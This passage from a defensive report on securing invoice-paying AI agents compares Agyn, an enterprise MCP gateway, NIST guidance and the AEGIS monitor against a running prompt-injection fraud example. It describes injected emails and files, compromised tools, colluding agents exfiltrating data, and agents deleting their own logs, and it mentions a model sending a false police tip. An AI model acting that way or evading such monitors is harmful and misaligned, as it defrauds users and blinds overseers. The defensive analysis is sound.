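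The design enforces the company's decision to pay, and the decision was wrong. Accountants had ways of catching this before AI agents, such as comparing each invoice with a purchase order and a delivery note, or having different people add suppliers and approve invoices. The company still needs these checks, and may need them more because the assistant can pay within minutes of approval, which leaves less time for somebody to notice the mistake.

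### Agyn: a new identity for every task

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform for running many agents on Kubernetes. When an employee sends an agent a message, the platform starts a fresh copy of that agent for that user and conversation. The copy gets its own certificate as it starts. The platform deletes the copy's network identity when it shuts the copy down, by default after five minutes without activity.

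The certificate identifies the copy on a private encrypted network that blocks every connection the rules don't permit. Other rules determine who may configure an agent or take part in a conversation. If Dana's company used Agyn, a copy of the assistant working for Dana would have a different network identity from one working for her colleague.

Agyn also runs each tool server in its own container, with separate files and processes. The platform gives a secret only to the container that needs it, so the payment token would be in the payment tool's container, not the agent's. An agent that followed a planted instruction to search its own files would not find the token.

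In Agyn, the containers for one agent share a local network connection, so a compromised mail tool might be able to send calls to the payment tool unless the payment tool checks who is calling. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in thousands of MCP servers. Agyn also saves the agent's workspace and reattaches it when the conversation resumes. The agent gets a new certificate but keeps its old files, so a planted note about Northfield's bank could survive the restart.

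Benkovich and Valkov evaluate Agyn by comparing its features with those of four other platforms in a table. Only Agyn has all seven features, but Benkovich and Valkov chose the features and work for the company that makes Agyn. The table also uses the same symbol for "partial" and "unknown". They report no attack tests, measurements of delay or user numbers. They list hard spending limits and broader coverage of the permission rules as unfinished work, and spending limits would matter a good deal to an agent that makes payments.

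### An enterprise gateway in production

*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* reports on a system that already handles calls to dozens of internal MCP servers for a company's entire workforce. Employees install one shared connector and log in through the company's usual login page.

After an employee logs in, the gateway keeps the resulting token, so it never reaches her computer. The gateway gives her software a session handle instead, a meaningless string that the gateway can match to the token. It renews the token when necessary so that she doesn't have to log in again. Unless the gateway ties the handle to a key or device, anyone who copies the handle can make calls as that employee until the session ends.

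Some systems behind the gateway accept only a shared service account. When an employee asks to use one of these systems, the gateway identifies her, checks that she may use the account, and only then attaches the account's credential. It logs both her name and the account's. Without the permission check, anyone who could reach the tool would get all the service account's rights, which is the confused deputy problem again.

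With the gateway, the company also needed only one query to list what every agent had done for every user in the past month, when a security review required it. Before, each server kept its own log or none, and removing a departing employee's access meant contacting every server's team.

These are the deployers' own observations. They give no figures for delay, attacks stopped, wrongly blocked calls or the time spent on upkeep.

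| Part of the trace | Agyn | Enterprise gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the agent | A new certificate for each running copy | An entry in the token when an agent acts for a user |
| Storage of secrets | In the container of the tool that needs them | In the gateway |
| Authority of the user | Each copy works for one user | The gateway checks the user's role |
| Rule for one exact payment | Not described | Left to the system behind the gateway |
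| Tracking where data came from | Not described | Not described |
| Measurements of security or delay | None | None |

Both designs identify the caller and keep the credentials for other systems away from the agent. Neither description mentions the hash check in step 4 or the isolated model in step 5. Dana's company would also have to add the checks in steps 7 and 9, which stop the payment to account 20449078.

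### One gateway or a check at every service

With a central gateway, a company can enforce its rules, revoke an employee's access and search the records in one place. The identity specialist Michael Schwartz objects that the company then trusts everything behind the gateway. He wants a policy engine at each service.

His objection follows from the definition of zero trust. In Rose and colleagues' airport comparison, the gateway is the checkpoint and the services behind it are the departure area. An intruder who can contact an MCP server directly is already past the checkpoint.

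The enterprise gateway partly solves this problem. Each server behind it uses shared software to verify the signature, audience and expiry time of the gateway's token, so a direct call without a valid token fails. The gateway controls which tools an employee may use, and the system that holds the data controls which records she may see.

That division doesn't work with shared service accounts. If Dana's request reaches the finance system under the account `finance-automation`, the system applies that account's rights and can't check Dana's, so her permission depends entirely on the gateway. Schwartz's objection is strongest here, because one mistake in the gateway's rules could give an employee access to everything the account can reach.

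A policy engine at each service would catch some of those mistakes, but it would also bring back part of the problem that led the company to build a gateway. Dozens of teams had each chosen their own way to authenticate callers, and some didn't authenticate them at all. Dozens of policy engines could similarly end up enforcing different rules. A company can reduce this risk by writing the rules centrally and distributing them to the engines, but it then has to make sure every service uses the current version.

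For Dana's company, the answer depends on who owns the service. The company can put a policy engine next to its own invoice system, where the engine can check access to individual invoices. It can't install one at the outside payment provider, so the proxy is the last place the company can compare the account number with its own record. In both cases a gateway is useful for login, revocation and logging, as long as the services don't treat every call from it as permitted.

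### Cutting off the agent

Sooner or later a policy will permit a harmful call. The company then has to notice it, stop the agent and find out what happened.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes ten practices that NIST, the NSA and the American cybersecurity agency CISA published on 16 October 2026 for such incidents. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, but they can also apply to companies that use agents. The agencies recommend building ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly, and designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

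The agencies' definition of a "control incident" covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take, such as unauthorized financial transactions. It counts a prompt injection as an instruction, so it excludes Dana's fraud. This distinction is useful for studying how models behave by themselves, but a company that pays the wrong account needs to stop the agent whether or not anyone instructed it.

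How quickly it can do so depends on which credential it withdraws:

| Action | When the assistant loses access to payments |
|---|---|
| Stop renewing its certificate | Within an hour |
| Stop issuing its tokens | Within ten minutes |
| Block the assistant at the proxy | At its next call |

The company should therefore block the assistant at the proxy first and then withdraw the credentials. If the assistant has a refresh token, the company must revoke that as well. These steps don't recover a completed payment, so somebody has to call the bank if one has gone through. Before restarting the assistant, the company has to remove the planted email and any notes the assistant made from it.

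### Logs that the agent cannot change

An agent that can edit its own log can delete the evidence of what it did, whether planted text tells it to or it acts on its own. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that investigators should treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim and look for evidence in the log of the system that received them. In Dana's case, that is the payment provider's log. The co-founder has a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice is sound because the assistant has no access to the provider's records.

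A company can also make changes to its own log detectable with a hash chain. Each entry *e*<sub>i</sub> gets a hash that depends on the one before it:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ e<sub>i</sub>)

If someone changes the record of Tuesday's payment, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An intruder who controls the log server could recalculate the whole chain, so the company should regularly store the latest hash somewhere else.

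It should also keep the logs for a long time. The same article reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and that the tip went unnoticed for 72 days. By then, a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of the incident to examine.

### AEGIS watches what the agent does

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, built AEGIS, a monitoring system for scientific computing clusters, which are large groups of machines that run jobs for many users. Their main concern is an authorized agent that has been hijacked. The agent inherits its user's access to every project, and it can send stolen data out through its ordinary encrypted connection to the company that runs its model.

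AEGIS works like this:

1. Before a job starts, someone writes a profile of what the agent may do, or a model drafts one from the task. The profile covers files, network addresses, tools, running time, amounts of data and contact with other agents. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job.
2. On each machine, a small program in the core of the operating system watches six kinds of system call. These are the requests that any program must make to open, read or write a file, connect to another machine, send data or start another program.
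3. Every second, the machine sends a signed summary to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the summary with the profile. It also looks for one agent writing a file that another agent reads soon afterwards, which could be a way of passing on stolen data.
5. Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, removes its access to shared files, suspends the job, or ends the job and revokes its credentials.

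The verifier records its decisions in a hash-chained log. The monitoring runs in the operating system, so an agent can't avoid it by omitting something from its own report. However, AEGIS can't protect a machine whose operating system an intruder already controls.

Li and colleagues tested four classes of attack: instructions hidden in a shared data file, instructions that a different user's job left in a temporary folder on the same machine, instructions supplied by a compromised tool, and two agents working together to move data out. On a real machine, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about half a second.

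The delay comes from the reporting interval. If an attack starts halfway through a one-second interval, the next report comes half a second later. Reporting every 100 milliseconds cut the delay to about 50 milliseconds, and reporting every ten seconds raised it to five seconds.

The agents sent a median of at most 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them. That number depends on the attacks as much as on AEGIS. An agent sending 100 megabytes per second could send 50 megabytes in half a second, and even 519 bytes can hold several passwords.

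### What the 75% and 100% figures mean

Li and colleagues replayed the four attacks in a controlled test, turning off one part of AEGIS at a time to find out which parts mattered.

| Configuration | Attacks detected, of 4 |
|---|---|
| Everything on | 4 |
| No search for known injection phrases | 3 |
| No limits on amounts of data | 3 |
| No special rules for sensitive files | 3 |
| No comparison between agents | 3 |
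| Rules about file locations only | 0 |

Li and colleagues report 75% detection from behavioral constraints alone and 100% with signatures, which are patterns found in known injections. There were only four attacks, so the difference is one attack, in which a compromised tool returned recognizable instructions. A reworded instruction might not match any pattern. The signature search is also off by default.

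A simple list of permitted folders detected nothing on its own, so the 75% depends on more than that list. Each part caught exactly the attack that matched it, which shows that the parts do different jobs. But Li and colleagues designed both the attacks and the defenses, so the percentages don't estimate how many attacks AEGIS would stop from someone trying to avoid it. The same caution applies to their comparison with other methods, in which network leak detection, file auditing and strict sandboxing each caught two of the four attacks, and analyzing each agent separately caught none.

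AEGIS raised no false alarms in six legitimate workflows with 42 actions. That is encouraging but a small sample. If each action had a 7% chance of causing a false alarm, a test of 42 independent actions would still have about a one in 20 chance of producing none:

(1 − 0.07)<sup>42</sup> ≈ 0.05

AEGIS would probably not catch the payment to account 20449078. The assistant is allowed to connect to the payment provider, and the system calls show the connection and the amount of data sent but not the account number inside the encrypted message. AEGIS would be more useful if a planted email led the assistant to open payroll files or contact an unknown server. Even then, it reacts after the first harmful step, so it is better at limiting a long theft of data than at stopping a single bank transfer.

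AEGIS also accepts whatever the agent does within the profile, so a profile that allows too much weakens the protection AEGIS gives. Li and colleagues recommend that people review the profiles for high-security uses, including any that a model drafted.

### How NIST and Anthropic's advice compares

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published for NIST on 27 October, sets out ten principles. They are based partly on more than 600 responses to NIST's February concept paper, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

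| NIST's advice, as Biometric Update summarizes it | Where it appears in the trace |
|---|---|
| Give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it | Steps 2 and 3 |
| Keep access minimal, temporary and revocable | The ten-minute token and the block at the proxy |
| Separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try | The model proposes in step 6, and the policy decides in step 9 |
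| Involve people when the stakes rise | First payments to new suppliers, and changes of account |
| Keep a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter | Step 12 |

NIST holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that stopping a confused deputy takes several measures together, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions that always give the same answer for the same facts. The trace combines these measures and adds two checks that are not in the summary, one on the tool descriptions in step 4 and one on the origin of the arguments in step 7.

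NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. Biometric Update doesn't report which principles are affected, but the trace shows some gaps. In November 2026, the specification for presenting a SPIFFE identity to an OAuth server was still a draft. MCP's authorization rules don't include the token exchange that identifies both Dana and the assistant in one token. MCP calls also have no standard field for the source of an account number, so the label in step 7 stays inside the company's own software.

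NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said at a conference that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when his center starts this kind of project, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST plans to test the principles in demonstrations with commercial products and then publish a practice guide. A company that builds the whole trace before then will have to write some of the connections itself.

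Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) introduces a guide with three levels (Foundation, Advanced and Optimized) so that an organization can choose one that suits its experience and tolerance for risk. An eight-phase plan covers identity, limited access, sandboxing, checks on inputs and outputs, and protection of memory. Much of this, including cryptographic identities and permissions for each task, matches the trace.

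Anthropic also discusses memory, which doesn't come up in this trace because the assistant keeps no notes. If the company allowed the assistant to keep notes, they would have to be labeled by source like any other data.

Anthropic warns that monitoring has to detect attacks that succeed through persistence. The trace only partly helps. A payment denied in step 9 leaves a record, so the company can notice three attempts to pay the same unknown account, but a planted email that the isolated model ignores leaves no record.

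### Delay, upkeep and blocked work

The checks themselves take very little time. In separate tests, Liu's gateway, Kim and Kang's version check, and Ding and colleagues' attestation added a total of about 13 milliseconds, roughly 0.3% of the 4.6 seconds GPT-6.1 Sol typically took to respond.

Monitoring also adds little overhead in most conditions. AEGIS's verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's capacity at one report per second. In simulated tests with a mix of jobs, the total overhead rose from 1.1% with ten agents to 4.0% with 500. Tests that only opened or read files took 24% to 28% longer, so monitoring would slow a job that handles millions of small files more than it would slow an accounts assistant.

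The extra model calls add time. If the isolated model needs 4.6 seconds for each of 40 emails and reads them one after another, step 5 takes about three minutes. The company can run the calls at the same time, but a three-minute delay is acceptable for a weekly payment run. The longest delay comes when a colleague has to call a supplier about a new account, which could take a day.

The design also gives the company more services that can fail. A payment needs the login service, SPIRE, the proxy, the decision point and the invoice system. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five work together

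0.999<sup>5</sup> ≈ 99.5%

of the time, which leaves about 44 hours a year when the assistant can't pay. The company could shorten this with backup systems, but letting payments through whenever the decision point is offline would give an attacker a reason to take it offline.

Upkeep is harder to estimate, because the studies of Agyn, the enterprise gateway and AEGIS don't measure it. Someone has to approve a new hash whenever a tool's description changes, keep supplier records accurate, label the fields of each new data source and revoke access for employees who leave the team. Agyn lets a company store an agent's settings in files that colleagues review before a change takes effect. This makes mistakes easier to find and undo, but people still have to do the reviewing.

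The checks block more legitimate work in some jobs than in others. In tests, Liu's gateway and CaMeL lowered agents' task completion rates by between 11 and 22 percentage points. The drop should be smaller at Dana's company, because paying approved invoices follows the same steps every week. The checks will still block some legitimate payments, such as one to a supplier that has changed banks but hasn't yet confirmed the new account.

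The company can't make up for this by asking Dana to approve everything. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes NIST's August post, which lists "overusing Human-in-the-Loop approvals" among the poor practices that bring back old vulnerabilities. If one payment in 40 needs a person's approval, Dana's team would review about 50 a year and have time to call the supplier about each one.
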